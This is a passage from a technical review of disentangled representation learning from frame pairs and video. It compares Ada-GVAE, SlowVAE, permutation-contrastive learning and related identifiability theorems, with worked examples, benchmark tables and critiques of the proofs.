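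If five components have a standard deviation of 0.2 in both frames, each component's divergence is the squared difference between its two means, divided by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

| Component | Earlier mean | Later mean | δ | Mean used for decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.20 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0.20, then 1.00 |
| Pose | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.52 for both |
| Expression | −0.30 | −0.38 | 0.08 | −0.34 for both |
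| Camera height | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 for both |
| Background | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.70 for both |

The threshold is (8 + 0)/2 = 4, so only the lamp counts as changed. The averaging resembles the clamping method from 2015 but needs no label. As with the gate from 2016, the components that are not averaged must encode any difference between the frames.

The rule can misclassify a moderate change as no change. Suppose the camera did move, from 1.10 to 1.50. Its divergence is 0.16/0.08 = 2, which is below 4, so the method averages the two heights to 1.30 and reconstructs both frames with the wrong height. When all spreads are equal and at least one component stays still, a component must move at least 71 percent as far as the fastest one to count as changed. The camera example contradicts Locatello and colleagues' remark that the rule always finds the right k if the encoder is disentangled.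 The rule works best when changed factors move by similar amounts and the others do not move at all.

### Fifteen thousand models

To test the method, Locatello and colleagues trained 9,000 models on single images and 6,000 on pairs. They used five data sets: three of rendered objects, one of photographed toys (SmallNORB) and one of a real robot arm (MPI3D). They made each pair by drawing one set of factor values, redrawing up to k of them, and looking up the matching images, rather than by taking frames from video. In the main comparison, they chose k at random for each pair, from one to one less than the number of factors.

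The table gives median scores in percent. For single images, it shows the best of six methods, chosen separately for each measure.

| Data set | DCI, single images | DCI, Ada-GVAE | Information gap, single images | Information gap, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4 | 47.9 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| Cars3D | 27.8 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| SmallNORB | 32.7 | 33.8 | 24.1 | 25.6 |
| Shapes3D | 70.9 | 94.6 | 35.9 | 56.2 |
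| MPI3D | 28.7 | 40.1 | 28.6 | 28.4 |

Training on pairs helped a great deal on the rendered scenes but hardly at all on the toys. On the robot arm, it raised DCI by 11 points but did not change the mutual information gap. The typical model came close to full separation only on Shapes3D.

Ada-GVAE did best when exactly one factor changed, and its scores fell steadily as k, the number of changed factors, rose. When all factors but one changed, its scores were close to those of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The overlap premise would suggest the opposite for dSprites, which has five factors, because k = 1 violates the premise and k = 4 satisfies it. The argument from several shared sets explains why k = 1 can work. For k = 4, the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and does not account for how hard it is to find the one component that stayed equal.

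Locatello and colleagues also trained versions of the method with a label for one factor that had changed. The label usually helped when no other factor had changed. When others had changed too, the results were worse than without the label, because the method averaged components that should have stayed separate.

Perhaps the most useful finding is that the reconstruction error after averaging tracked how well a model separated the factors, unlike the reconstruction error of single-image models. Picking a good run therefore no longer required labels. When a code is entangled, averaging its components removes part of the change between frames, which makes the rebuilt frames less accurate. Models chosen by the error after averaging alone were competitive with single-image models chosen using the true factor values.

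The same error also predicted how useful a code was in four further tests:

- **Predicting factors.** Classifiers trained on codes with low error were generally more accurate at naming the factor values, with between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples.
- **Shifted data.** A classifier might learn shapes from red objects only and then face objects of every other colour. Accuracy fell, but it stayed well above guessing from the frequencies of the classes, and codes with low error did better.
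- **Fairness.** Predictions from low-error codes depended less on a sensitive factor that the classifier was not supposed to use.
- **Visual puzzles.** A network had to choose which of six pictures completes a three-by-three grid. Better codes helped it learn from few examples, but the advantage disappeared with more training.

These are correlations across trained models, so they don't isolate the effect of disentanglement. A code with low reconstruction error tends to retain more information about the image, which would help a classifier even if the factors were mixed.

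### What a known change guarantees

Sometimes the kind of change is known in advance. For example, Szabó and colleagues point out that the two images from a stereo camera differ only in viewpoint. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what kinds of disentanglement such knowledge can guarantee. They split disentanglement into two properties. A component is consistent with a factor if the factor stays fixed whenever the component does, even when other components change. It is restricted to a factor if changing the component alone changes no other factor.

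A component can be consistent with one factor and still affect another when it changes. Suppose component 1 holds the lamp and component 2 holds the sum of lamp and pose. A lamp at 0.2 and a pose at 0.5 give the code (0.2, 0.7). Component 1 is consistent because the lamp stays at 0.2 as long as the component does. But raising component 1 to 0.9 while component 2 stays at 0.7 makes the decoder draw a lamp at 0.9 and a pose of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so relighting the face also turns it.

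| Information about one factor | Guaranteed property |
|---|---|
| Labels with its value | Consistency |
| Pairs that share only this factor | Consistency |
| Pairs in which only this factor changes | Restrictiveness |
| Labels for which of two images has the larger value | Consistency |

Shu and colleagues also proved rules for combining these guarantees. If consistency holds for lamp and pose together, and for pose and expression together, it also holds for pose alone. Restrictiveness combines in the same way. If either property holds for each individual factor, the whole code is disentangled, so pairs with one known change per factor are enough to disentangle any number of factors.

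Locatello and colleagues describe their premises as strictly weaker than those of Shu and colleagues, since they need to know only how many factors changed (k), not which ones. But their theorem also requires independent, continuous factors, while Shu and colleagues allow correlated and discrete ones, so neither theorem is a special case of the other.

The distinction between the two properties also reveals an error in the proof by Locatello and colleagues. In an intermediate step, they claim that if the same factors are shared in every pair, the changing components of the code cannot depend on those shared factors. Suppose the lamp stays fixed within each pair while pose and expression, both Gaussian with equal variance, change. A code could rotate pose and expression by an angle that depends on the lamp. The two rotated values are still independent Gaussians with equal variance, and their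 values in the second frame are still drawn independently of those in the first. The code therefore fits the data perfectly, although both changing components depend on the lamp. The theorem still holds because its final step needs only the components that stay equal.

Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on Shapes3D, each with information about a single factor or a combination of factors. The models generally had the targeted property, as predicted, but consistency and restrictiveness also rose and fell together, which the theory doesn't require. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' own biases, and think it has misled researchers into crediting the supervision. One of their examples is *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019), which uses labels for whether two images are similar in one factor. The method improved separation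 substantially, but if Shu and colleagues are right, part of the gain came from the network and may not carry over to other data.

### When nothing stays exactly the same

In many recordings, every factor changes at least a little. Bing, Fortuin and Rätsch (2021) tested this case in *On Disentanglement in Gaussian Process Variational Autoencoders*, using artificial sequences of 100 images from four of the standard data sets. All factors could change at every step, smoothly but at different speeds. Ada-GVAE, trained on neighbouring images, still beat all the single-image methods on DCI. A likely reason is that its threshold separates fast factors from slow ones even when all of them change.

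Ada-GVAE came second to the researchers' own model, which assumes that every component changes smoothly but allows each to change at a different speed. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because the researchers generated the sequences from a similar smooth process and because their model takes a whole sequence as input, while Ada-GVAE takes two images.

The difference was larger on hospital records of more than 33,000 patients, with 18 measurements every five minutes. Ada-GVAE scored 0.133 on an adapted version of DCI, and the smooth model scored 0.325. Nobody knows the true factors behind such records, so the score depends on how a medical expert grouped the measurements. The smooth model was also better at predicting which patients died, a test that did not use the grouping. It scored 0.769 and Ada-GVAE 0.684, where 0.5 is chance.

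Theory covers approximate sparsity less well than other violations. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (2022) extends the guarantees to factors that cause one another, as when a switch turns on a lamp. Ahuja and colleagues show that a learner that allows for more changes than really occur still recovers groups of factors, but may mix the factors within a group. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) likewise recovers only groups when a single intervention may affect several factors. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) gives a general theory for assumptions that are slightly wrong, but leaves the approximate recovery of individual factors to future work.

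Klindt, Schott and Sharma (2020) found in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* that objects in natural films mostly make small movements and occasionally large jumps. A factor that a strict model would treat as identical in both frames has therefore usually changed slightly.

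## Small steps and rare jumps in natural video

Nobody knows the true factors behind an ordinary video, so Klindt and colleagues measured stand-ins computed from object masks, which are the sets of pixels that annotators have marked as belonging to each object. The masks came from two public collections, one of YouTube clips with many kinds of objects and one of pedestrians in street scenes from a benchmark for self-driving cars. For each mask, the researchers computed the area and the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, then recorded how much each quantity changed by the next annotated frame. This gave 234,652 transitions from YouTube, where annotated frames are a sixth of a second apart, and 82,506 from the driving video, which has 14 to 30 frames per second.

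### The shape of a step

To describe the mixture of small movements and rare jumps in these data, Klindt and colleagues fitted a generalised Laplace distribution, in which a step d has a probability density proportional to

exp(−λ|d|^α).

A higher rate λ makes all the steps smaller. The shape α determines how sharply the steps divide into small and large ones. A shape of 2 gives the Gaussian, and a shape of 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a pointed peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Lower values of α give a sharper peak and longer tails. The three distributions in this table have the same standard deviation.

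| Shape | Steps below a tenth of a standard deviation | Steps above four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 8% | 0.006% |
| 1 (Laplace) | 13% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.0% |

The shapes that fitted the masks best were mostly close to 0.5.

| Video | Area | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

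The Gaussian fitted much worse in all six cases. The Laplace distribution closed three quarters to nine tenths of the log-likelihood gap between the Gaussian and the best fit, so it is a reasonable simplification.

These figures pool thousands of objects, so they don't show that any single object alternates between near-rest and sudden jumps. A pedestrian close to the camera crosses more pixels per frame than a distant one. Even if each pedestrian moved in Gaussian steps, differences in their typical step size would give the pooled steps a sharp peak and long tails too. The masks record movement in the image, not in three-dimensional space. The researchers also left out pairs in which the object was missing from one frame, so the data exclude sudden appearances and disappearances.

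### Why absolute change reveals the axes

When the lamp moves by one unit and the head stays still, the separate code changes by (1, 0) and the code rotated by 45 degrees changes by (0.71, 0.71), ignoring signs.

| Code | Step | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

The Gaussian density depends on the sum of squares, so both steps are equally probable under it, and a squared penalty is the same for both codes. The Laplace density depends on the sum of absolute values, and at a rate of 6 it makes the turned step about 12 times less probable than the original.

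On some pairs, the turned code has a lower sum of absolute changes than the separate code. If the lamp changes by a and the head by b, the sum for the separate code is |a| + |b|. The absolute changes in the turned code are |a + b|/√2 and |a − b|/√2, which always add up to √2 times the larger of |a| and |b|. The turned code therefore has the lower sum whenever the smaller change is more than 41 percent of the larger one. For the step (1, 1), its sum is 1.41 instead of 2.

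Training depends on the average over many pairs. If the two factors move independently, rotating the code by 45 degrees raises the average sum by 6 percent for Laplace steps and by 15 percent for steps with a shape of 0.5, but doesn't change it for Gaussian steps. Steps as sparse as those in the masks should therefore reveal the axes more clearly than Laplace steps do, if they are independent.

Factors that often change together can reverse the preference. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) gives an example from a related problem without video, where a method chooses axes for a table of numbers by minimising the sum of absolute values. Three groups of rows each use a single component, while in a fourth group the first two components both equal 1. If the fourth group is larger than each of the others, the method is biased towards the wrong axes. A car driving towards the camera can look larger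 and drift sideways at the same time, and enough frame pairs like this could have a similar effect.

### The theorem and its proof

Klindt and colleagues proved that the individual factors can be identified when their steps between frames are sparse. Their theorem assumes that the factors in the earlier frame are independent standard Gaussians. Each factor's new value is drawn independently from a generalised Laplace distribution centred on its old value. The distribution has the same rate and shape for every factor, and the shape must be below 2. A rendering function turns the factor values into a frame, and different values always produce different frames.

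Suppose a learned model of the same form, with the same shape and rate, produces every pair of frames with the correct probability. Its components must then match the true factors, except possibly in order and sign. Their scale is also fixed, because each component must follow a standard Gaussian distribution in the earlier frame.

The proof studies the map h from the true factor values to the learned code for the same image. Both describe the same pairs, so h must leave the probabilities of pairs unchanged. Comparing the logarithms of the densities gives

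λ [D(z, z′) − D(h(z), h(z′))] = ½ [‖z′‖² − ‖h(z′)‖²],

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared factor values and D(z, z′) is the sum of |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α over all factors. The rest follows in four steps:

1. If the two frames are identical, both values of D are zero, so the right-hand side must be zero too. This holds for every frame, so h preserves lengths, measured from the centre.
2. The right-hand side is therefore zero for all pairs, and h must also preserve D.
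3. By a classical theorem of Mazur and Ulam, a one-to-one map of the whole space onto itself that preserves distances is linear, apart from a shift. Preserving lengths from the centre rules out the shift.
4. If one factor moves by one unit, h turns this into some step v. The squares of v's entries must add up to 1 because of the first step, and their absolute values raised to the power α must add up to 1 because of the second. With α below 2, both are possible only if v has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

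The 45-degree rotation fails at the last step because, for α = 1, the squares of the entries 0.71 and 0.71 add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 1.41, not 1. With α = 2, the two conditions would be the same, and every rotation would satisfy them.

The third step has a gap for shapes below 1, which include all six values fitted to the masks. The Mazur–Ulam theorem applies to distances that come from a norm, and D does not come from one for these shapes. The conclusion still holds if we reorder the argument. Since h also preserves volume, a version of the fourth step works for very short steps around almost every point, without first assuming that h is linear. Near such a point, h can only reorder and flip the axes. It therefore preserves ordinary straight-line distances, so the Mazur–Ulam theorem applies.

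### Premises that video strains

Sparse steps in each factor are not enough to separate the factors if their large steps tend to happen together. Suppose each frame pair has a speed s, and the steps of the lamp and head are s times two independent Gaussians. If s is usually small and occasionally large, each factor makes many tiny steps and a few big ones. But the joint distribution of the two steps is rotationally symmetric, so a rotated code fits just as well. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the steps are independent. In the masks, however, Klindt and colleagues found that two quantities changed together more often than they would if their steps were independent.

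The factors must also be more spread out in the later frame than in the earlier one. Each factor starts with a variance of 1, and each Laplace step adds 2/λ². With a rate of λ = 6, one step raises the variance to 1.06, which hardly matters for a single pair. Over 100 steps it would reach 6.6, whereas objects in real video mostly stay within the picture.

Klindt and colleagues justify the Gaussian premise with a slightly different process, in which factors keep drifting back towards their average. Each value is then a weighted sum of many small past steps, and such sums are nearly Gaussian even if the steps are not. This is a good reason to expect roughly Gaussian values, but the theorem's transition does not include this drift towards the average.

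The learner must also be given the right shape and rate, and the same rate must fit every factor. But the researchers used a shape of 1 for data with a shape near 0.5. Hidden objects also violate the rendering premise. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge most of these violations and treat the effect of a wrong model as an open question, so evidence that the method works on video must come from experiments.

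### Turning the assumption into a training objective

Their method, SlowVAE, is a variational autoencoder for frame pairs. With x and x′ for the two frames and z and z′ for their codes, training maximises

E[log p(x, x′|z, z′)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − γ E[KL(q(z′|x′) ‖ p(z′|z))].

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of both frames. The second is the usual penalty that keeps the earlier frame's code close to a standard Gaussian. The third, weighted by γ, compares the encoder's distribution for the later frame with a Laplace distribution centred on the earlier frame's code. Unlike Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE does not need to identify which components have changed.

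Klindt and colleagues chose the Laplace distribution because it gives a simple formula for the third term. They set the rate to 6 and γ to 10 using a ranking method that needs no labels, and kept these values for all 13 data sets. They also trained on every pair in both orders. Strictly speaking, this contradicts the theorem's growing spread, but the difference is small at a rate of 6.

The encoder's uncertainty smooths the absolute penalty. The third term contains the average of |z′ − z| over the encoder's distribution for z′. For steps much shorter than the spread of this distribution, the average rises almost as the square of the step length, so the penalty depends much less on whether the step lies along a true axis. With a spread of 0.2, which is close to the optimum of the third term alone for an unchanged component, turning a step of length 1 by 45 degrees from an axis raises its penalty,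 measured relative to no step, by 30 percent. For a step of length 0.1, the increase is only 1 percent.

This may matter a great deal for real video. The horizontal position in the driving masks changes between neighbouring frames with a standard deviation of about one pixel, in pictures 64 pixels wide. Most of these steps are probably too short for the blurred penalty to distinguish the axes well.

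Variational autoencoders can also drop a factor that has little effect on the data. In a test with two factors and a simple linear rendering, Klindt and colleagues shrank the second factor's effect to less than 40 percent of the first's, and the encoder stopped recording it, although the training loss kept improving. An invertible network, which computed the exact probability of each pair, recovered both factors. SlowVAE did much better when the data had many more dimensions than the code, as images do.

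### Scores on artificial and natural steps

The cleanest test of the sparse-step assumption used an invertible network. Klindt and colleagues generated 20 artificial factors, each of which kept 70 percent of its old value and added a Laplace step, and mixed them with networks of one to five layers. They compared the sparse-step model with permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell real frame pairs from randomly combined ones. With one mixing layer, the MCC was 99.7 percent for the sparse-step model and 99.8 percent for the contrastive method. With five layers, the sparse-step model scored 97.5 percent and the contrastive method 90.2 percent. Giving the contrastive method the same invertible network did not help, so the network's design doesn't explain the difference.

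The researchers built two image benchmarks from their measurements. KITTI Masks contains black-and-white outlines of pedestrians from the driving video, and its factors are the area and the two coordinates of the centre. Natural Sprites uses simple drawn shapes whose position and size follow real YouTube transitions. The table gives the MCC in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

| Data | Permutation-contrastive | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
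|---|---|---|---|
| Driving masks, 0.05 seconds apart | 52.6 | 62.6 | 66.1 |
| Driving masks, 0.15 seconds apart | 58.5 | 67.6 | 79.6 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous values | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

SlowVAE had a clear lead only on masks 0.15 seconds apart. At 0.05 seconds, it was 3.5 points ahead of Ada-GVAE, less than the standard deviation between runs of either method. In the SlowVAE run chosen for illustration at the longer gap, three components correlated 95, 81 and 95 percent with vertical position, horizontal position and size, and none correlated more than 10 percent with another factor. In the corresponding Ada-GVAE run, the matched correlations were 77, 65 and 86 percent, and unmatched correlations reached 27 percent.

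SlowVAE had no advantage on Natural Sprites. Klindt and colleagues point out that this benchmark also scores shape and orientation, and that MCC handles categories and angles poorly. A more basic difficulty is that shape and orientation stay fixed within every pair, so the steps contain no information that could separate the two, whereas all three scored factors change in the driving masks.

Dependence between the factors does not seem to be the main problem. The researchers removed it by combining steps from different clips, such as the horizontal step from one and the vertical step from another. SlowVAE's MCC on continuous Natural Sprites then rose from 49.1 to 52.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a version with discrete values, MCC fell from 52.6 to 49.9, and three of seven measures were significantly worse without the dependence. This is mild evidence that SlowVAE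 tolerates dependent steps, although the test covers only position and size.

Results on the standard data sets are mixed. Klindt and colleagues tested SlowVAE on pairs made much like those in the 2020 study by Locatello and colleagues, with a random number of factors redrawn. These large, unnatural changes fit Ada-GVAE's assumptions better than SlowVAE's. The table compares SlowVAE's median scores with those originally published for Ada-GVAE.

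| Data set | DCI, Ada-GVAE | DCI, SlowVAE | Information gap, Ada-GVAE | Information gap, SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 47.9 | 50.0 | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Cars3D | 54.0 | 48.9 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
| SmallNORB | 33.8 | 28.8 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
| Shapes3D | 94.6 | 82.6 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| MPI3D | 40.1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 32.2 |

Ada-GVAE has the higher DCI on four of the five data sets, and SlowVAE has the higher mutual information gap on four. The claim that SlowVAE outperforms earlier methods therefore depends on the measure. SlowVAE's results are still impressive, since it used one setting throughout and these pairs violate its assumptions.

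### The longer gap and the Gaussian comparison

All three methods did better with masks 0.15 seconds apart than with neighbouring frames, and SlowVAE gained the most. Its score rose further at somewhat longer gaps and then levelled off. Klindt and colleagues offer two explanations. Frames further apart differ more, so each pair contains more information. As the gap grows, the fitted shape parameter also rises towards 1, the value for the Laplace distribution that SlowVAE assumes, though it stays below 1.

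Their own comparison with Gaussian steps favours the first explanation. They replaced the Laplace distribution in the third term with the encoder's Gaussian distribution for the earlier frame, which turns the method into a version of slow feature analysis. They tried six weights for this term, and the table shows the MCC for the best one.

| Data | Gaussian steps, best weight | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|
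| dSprites with Laplace steps | 52.0 | 69.8 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous values | 35.2 | 49.1 |
| Driving masks, 0.05 seconds apart | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Driving masks, 0.15 seconds apart | 78.2 | 79.6 |

The Gaussian version also gained about 15 points from the longer gap. A better match with the Laplace distribution cannot explain this gain, because the Gaussian version doesn't use that distribution.

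Klindt and colleagues conclude from the experiment that Gaussian steps lead to entangled codes, as their theorem predicts. The results on sprites support this, but on real masks the best Gaussian version came within 1.4 points of SlowVAE at the longer gap, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison favours the Gaussian version, because choosing its best weight requires knowing the true factors, and with other weights it scored as low as 60.7. Even so, it reached 78.2 at its best weight, so a model can come close to the right axes on these masks without a sparse-step penalty.

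The autoencoder itself probably helps, because variational autoencoders are implicitly biased toward components whose effects on the image are orthogonal. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the Gaussian version takes the spread of the steps from the encoder, while SlowVAE fixes the rate in advance.

Contrastive learning is a cleaner test because it has no decoder and needs no noise in the code. It pulls the codes of a frame pair together and pushes those of unrelated frames apart. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) applied it to the driving masks with SlowVAE's encoder and training settings. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) compared four contrastive losses on neighbouring frames, testing each with steps assumed to be either Laplace or Gaussian.

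| Loss | MCC with Laplace steps | MCC with Gaussian steps |
|---|---|---|
| δ-contr | 77.1 | 58.3 |
| δ-INCE | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| δ-NCE | 77.1 | 60.2 |
| δ-SCL | 75.8 | 66.2 |

The Laplace assumption raised the score by 9 to 19 points, and all four Laplace versions beat SlowVAE's 66.1 at the same gap. This is the best evidence here that the sparse steps of real objects help fix the axes. It also fits the idea that SlowVAE's noisy encoder blurs the penalty for short steps, although the methods differ in other ways.

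### How this fits with the theorem about Gaussian factors

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in 2026 that slowness recovers Gaussian factors up to a rotation. In their tests, which varied the distribution of the factor values, recovery was best for a shape of 2. The 2020 proof breaks down at a shape of 2, but its theorem restricts the distribution of the steps, so the two results need not conflict. The theorems also give different guarantees.

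| | 2020 theorem | 2026 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the earlier frame | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Steps | Sparse, with a shape below 2 | Gaussian, with a pull towards the average |
| Values in the later frame | More spread out | Same distribution as before |
| What the learner must do | Match the full distribution of pairs | Minimise squared change with a Gaussian code |
| What remains undetermined | Order and signs | Any rotation or reflection |

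Both theorems start from Gaussian values whose distribution is the same in every direction, so the values alone can't be used to identify the axes. In the 2026 theorem, the distribution of steps is also the same in every direction, which leaves the rotation undetermined. In the 2020 theorem, steps are more likely to lie along the axes, which lets the learner choose among the rotations.

No single process can satisfy both sets of premises exactly. If the values are Gaussian, keep the same distribution from frame to frame, and change through noise that does not depend on the current value, then the noise must also be Gaussian. The 2020 theorem avoids this constraint by letting the spread of the values grow from frame to frame.

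With small steps, however, a factor's values can be nearly Gaussian even when the noise in each step is clearly sparse. For example, if a factor keeps 95 percent of its value in each frame and adds Laplace noise, the excess kurtosis of its values is only about 0.15. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and it is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for the Laplace distribution.

The 2026 method cannot determine the axes of Gaussian factors, however sparse the steps in the data are, because it penalises squared change. A penalty on absolute change can use that sparsity to determine them.

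Experiments outside video also suggest that finding the right space is easier than finding the right axes. In one simulation in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, the true steps were Laplace but the model assumed Gaussian ones, and a linear readout of the learned code still explained 99.6 percent of the variance in the factors. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) measured both kinds of recovery for networks trained on labelled artificial data with five factors. An encoder with sparse outputs kept a high linear score but could be slow to find the right axes, and whether it found them depended heavily on the random starting point. Penalizing large network weights helped the encoder find the axes faster and more reliably.

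The two theorems give different reasons to avoid neighbouring frames. In the 2026 robot-arm recordings, the steps between neighbouring frames were far from Gaussian. Steps were closest to Gaussian at gaps of 8 and 16 frames, where recovery was generally best. The 2020 theorem requires steps to remain sparse at the chosen gap, as they did in the driving masks at every gap tested.

### Other routes to the individual factors

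Some recent results for video recover the individual factors without assuming sparse steps. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), a review, includes proofs that instead assume a sparse transition graph, in which each factor's next value depends on only a few factors in the previous frame. A sparse graph limits which factors influence one another, not how far they move. The lamp and the head could both take large steps in every frame and still have a sparse graph, as long as each depends only on its own past. A light that rarely jumps has sparse steps, but the graph isn't sparse if those jumps depend on everything else in the scene.

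*Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement* (2025) proves that individual factors are identifiable if the distribution of each factor's next value varies enough with the previous values. The proof does not rely on jumps being rare. It requires probability densities that can be differentiated three times, so it does not cover the Laplace-distributed steps that SlowVAE assumes. The Laplace density has a sharp point at zero, where it cannot be differentiated.

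## Factors whose futures can be predicted separately

Neither slowness nor sparse change can separate a wheel that turns by 100 degrees per frame from a ball bouncing next to it. Both objects move between every pair of frames, so the change is not sparse. Both also move fast. If a sine and a cosine describe the wheel's angle, each has a frame-to-frame correlation of cos 100° = −0.17. Scaled to unit variance, each has an average squared change of 2.35, compared with 2 for unrelated frames. Yet the wheel's next angle can be predicted from its present angle, and the ball's next position from its past motion. Knowing where the ball is does not help predict the wheel's angle.

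The assumption of separate futures puts this into a formula. For factors z₁ to z_d in the earlier frame and z₁′ to z_d′ in the later one,

p(z′|z) = p(z₁′|z₁) × p(z₂′|z₂) × … × p(z_d′|z_d).

Each factor's next value depends on its own past but not on the other factors, and the random part of one factor's step is independent of the random part of another's. A factor may be a group of numbers. For example, the ball needs both a height and a velocity, because it passes the same height going up and coming down. One frame does not show velocity, so the ball's past has to cover at least two frames.

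The assumption can also fail when factors change sparsely or slowly. Dominoes that fall one at a time change sparsely, but each fall depends on the neighbouring domino. A camera that slowly opens its aperture as daylight fades changes slowly, but its next setting depends on the light. The theorems about slow Gaussian factors and sparse steps already assumed that each factor's future can be predicted separately, and added a condition on the steps. The methods below use separate prediction as the training signal.

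### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

*Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2017) turns the assumption that factors' futures can be predicted separately into a classification task called permutation-contrastive learning. In its simplest form, half of the training pairs consist of a frame and its successor, and the other half combine a frame with one from a random time in the same recording. A network learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Both kinds contain ordinary frames from the recording, so the network can succeed only by learning how successive frames depend on each other.

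The ideal score for a pair is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs among real pairs than among shuffled ones. Take a lamp with Gaussian values and a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.9. A move from 1.0 to 0.9 is about 3.4 times as common among real pairs, and a move from 1.0 to −1.0 is about 3,500 times rarer. For factors with separate futures these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

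score(x, x′) = Σᵢ log [p(zᵢ′|zᵢ) / p(zᵢ′)].

Hyvärinen and Morioka gave the classifier the same form. An encoder h turns each frame into components, and the score is

Σᵢ Bᵢ(hᵢ(x), hᵢ(x′)),

where each Bᵢ is a learned function of one component's two values. Nothing in this sum combines component 1 of the earlier frame with component 2 of the later one. The true factors fit the form exactly, so the question is whether a blend of them could fit it too.

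The 45-degree turn of lamp and head is a good test. Let component 1 be 0 or 1 in the earlier frame and 0 in the later one, and let component 2 be 0 in the earlier frame and 0 or 1 in the later one. The table converts these values back into steps of the lamp and head and gives the penalty for each pair of steps. The penalty is the sum of the steps' absolute values if the steps follow a Laplace distribution, and half the sum of their squares if they are Gaussian.

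| Component 1, earlier | Component 2, later | Steps of lamp and head | Laplace penalty | Gaussian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.71 and −0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 1.0 |

Changing the earlier value of component 1 affects only B₁, and changing the later value of component 2 affects only B₂. The two effects must therefore add up when both values change. For Gaussian steps they do, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. For Laplace steps they would have to add up to 2.83, but the true penalty is 1.41. A classifier that uses the turned code cannot produce the ideal score, so training favours the separate code. (The other part of the score, p(zᵢ′), depends on the later frame alone and cancels in this comparison.)

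The proof replaces these finite differences with derivatives. For each factor it looks at

q(z, z′) = ∂² log p(z, z′) / ∂z ∂z′,

which measures how strongly the present value bears on the next one at a given point. Hyvärinen and Morioka require that q is never zero, so that the dependence over time doesn't vanish anywhere, and that q cannot be written as a constant times α(z) × α(z′) for any function α. If this holds for every factor, and the rendering is smooth and invertible, each component of a perfectly trained encoder is an invertible function of a single factor. Laplace steps are again not smooth enough for the proof, but a version with a rounded peak qualifies.

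*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) points out that the factors can have identical distributions, which Sprekeler and colleagues' 2014 extension of slow feature analysis does not allow. Even so, permutation-contrastive learning did not consistently beat SlowVAE in the tests on natural motion.

If shuffled pairs combine frames from different clips, a classifier can recognise most real pairs by their matching backgrounds without learning how anything moves. Drawing both frames from one clip removes this shortcut, but training then does not encourage the encoder to record the background.

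### Where Gaussian factors fail

For a Gaussian factor with frame-to-frame correlation ρ, q is the constant ρ/(1 − ρ²), which is the simplest case of the forbidden product form. Stretching the factor's scale nonlinearly doesn't help, because it only changes α. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that for such factors the method undoes the nonlinear part of the rendering but leaves the factors linearly mixed. If the factors have equal correlations, this mixing is the rotation ambiguity that slowness also leaves, and no method can resolve it from frame pairs alone.

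Unequal speeds remove the ambiguity. Suppose the lamp keeps 95 percent of its value from frame to frame and the head keeps 85 percent. The average next value of the turned component u₁ is then

0.90u₁ − 0.05u₂,

so predicting u₁ as well as possible requires u₂. The separate code needs no such cross-term. Permutation-contrastive learning can therefore separate Gaussian factors if all their speeds differ, as the method of Sprekeler and colleagues can. The cross-term is small, however, and it shrinks as the speeds become more alike, so a real network may need a lot of data to notice it.

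*FAR-JEPA* (2026) applies this idea to joint-embedding models, whose Gaussian penalty leaves the rotation undetermined. It fits a separate autoregressive law to each component, predicting the component's next value from its own recent values. The strength of this dependence and the amount of noise may vary with the context. The paper proves that the individual factors are identifiable, up to order and sign, if every two factors differ in their dependence or noise in at least some contexts.

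On artificial nonlinear mixtures, the correlation between factors and matched components was 99.7 percent. A joint-embedding model with the same network but no separate laws reached 74.3 percent, barely above the 71 percent that results from rotating two factors by 45 degrees. The gain disappeared when the researchers gave all factors the same law or shuffled the contexts. This is strong evidence that differences between the factors' laws, rather than another feature of the network, fixed the axes, although the mixtures were not images.

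### One predictor for each factor

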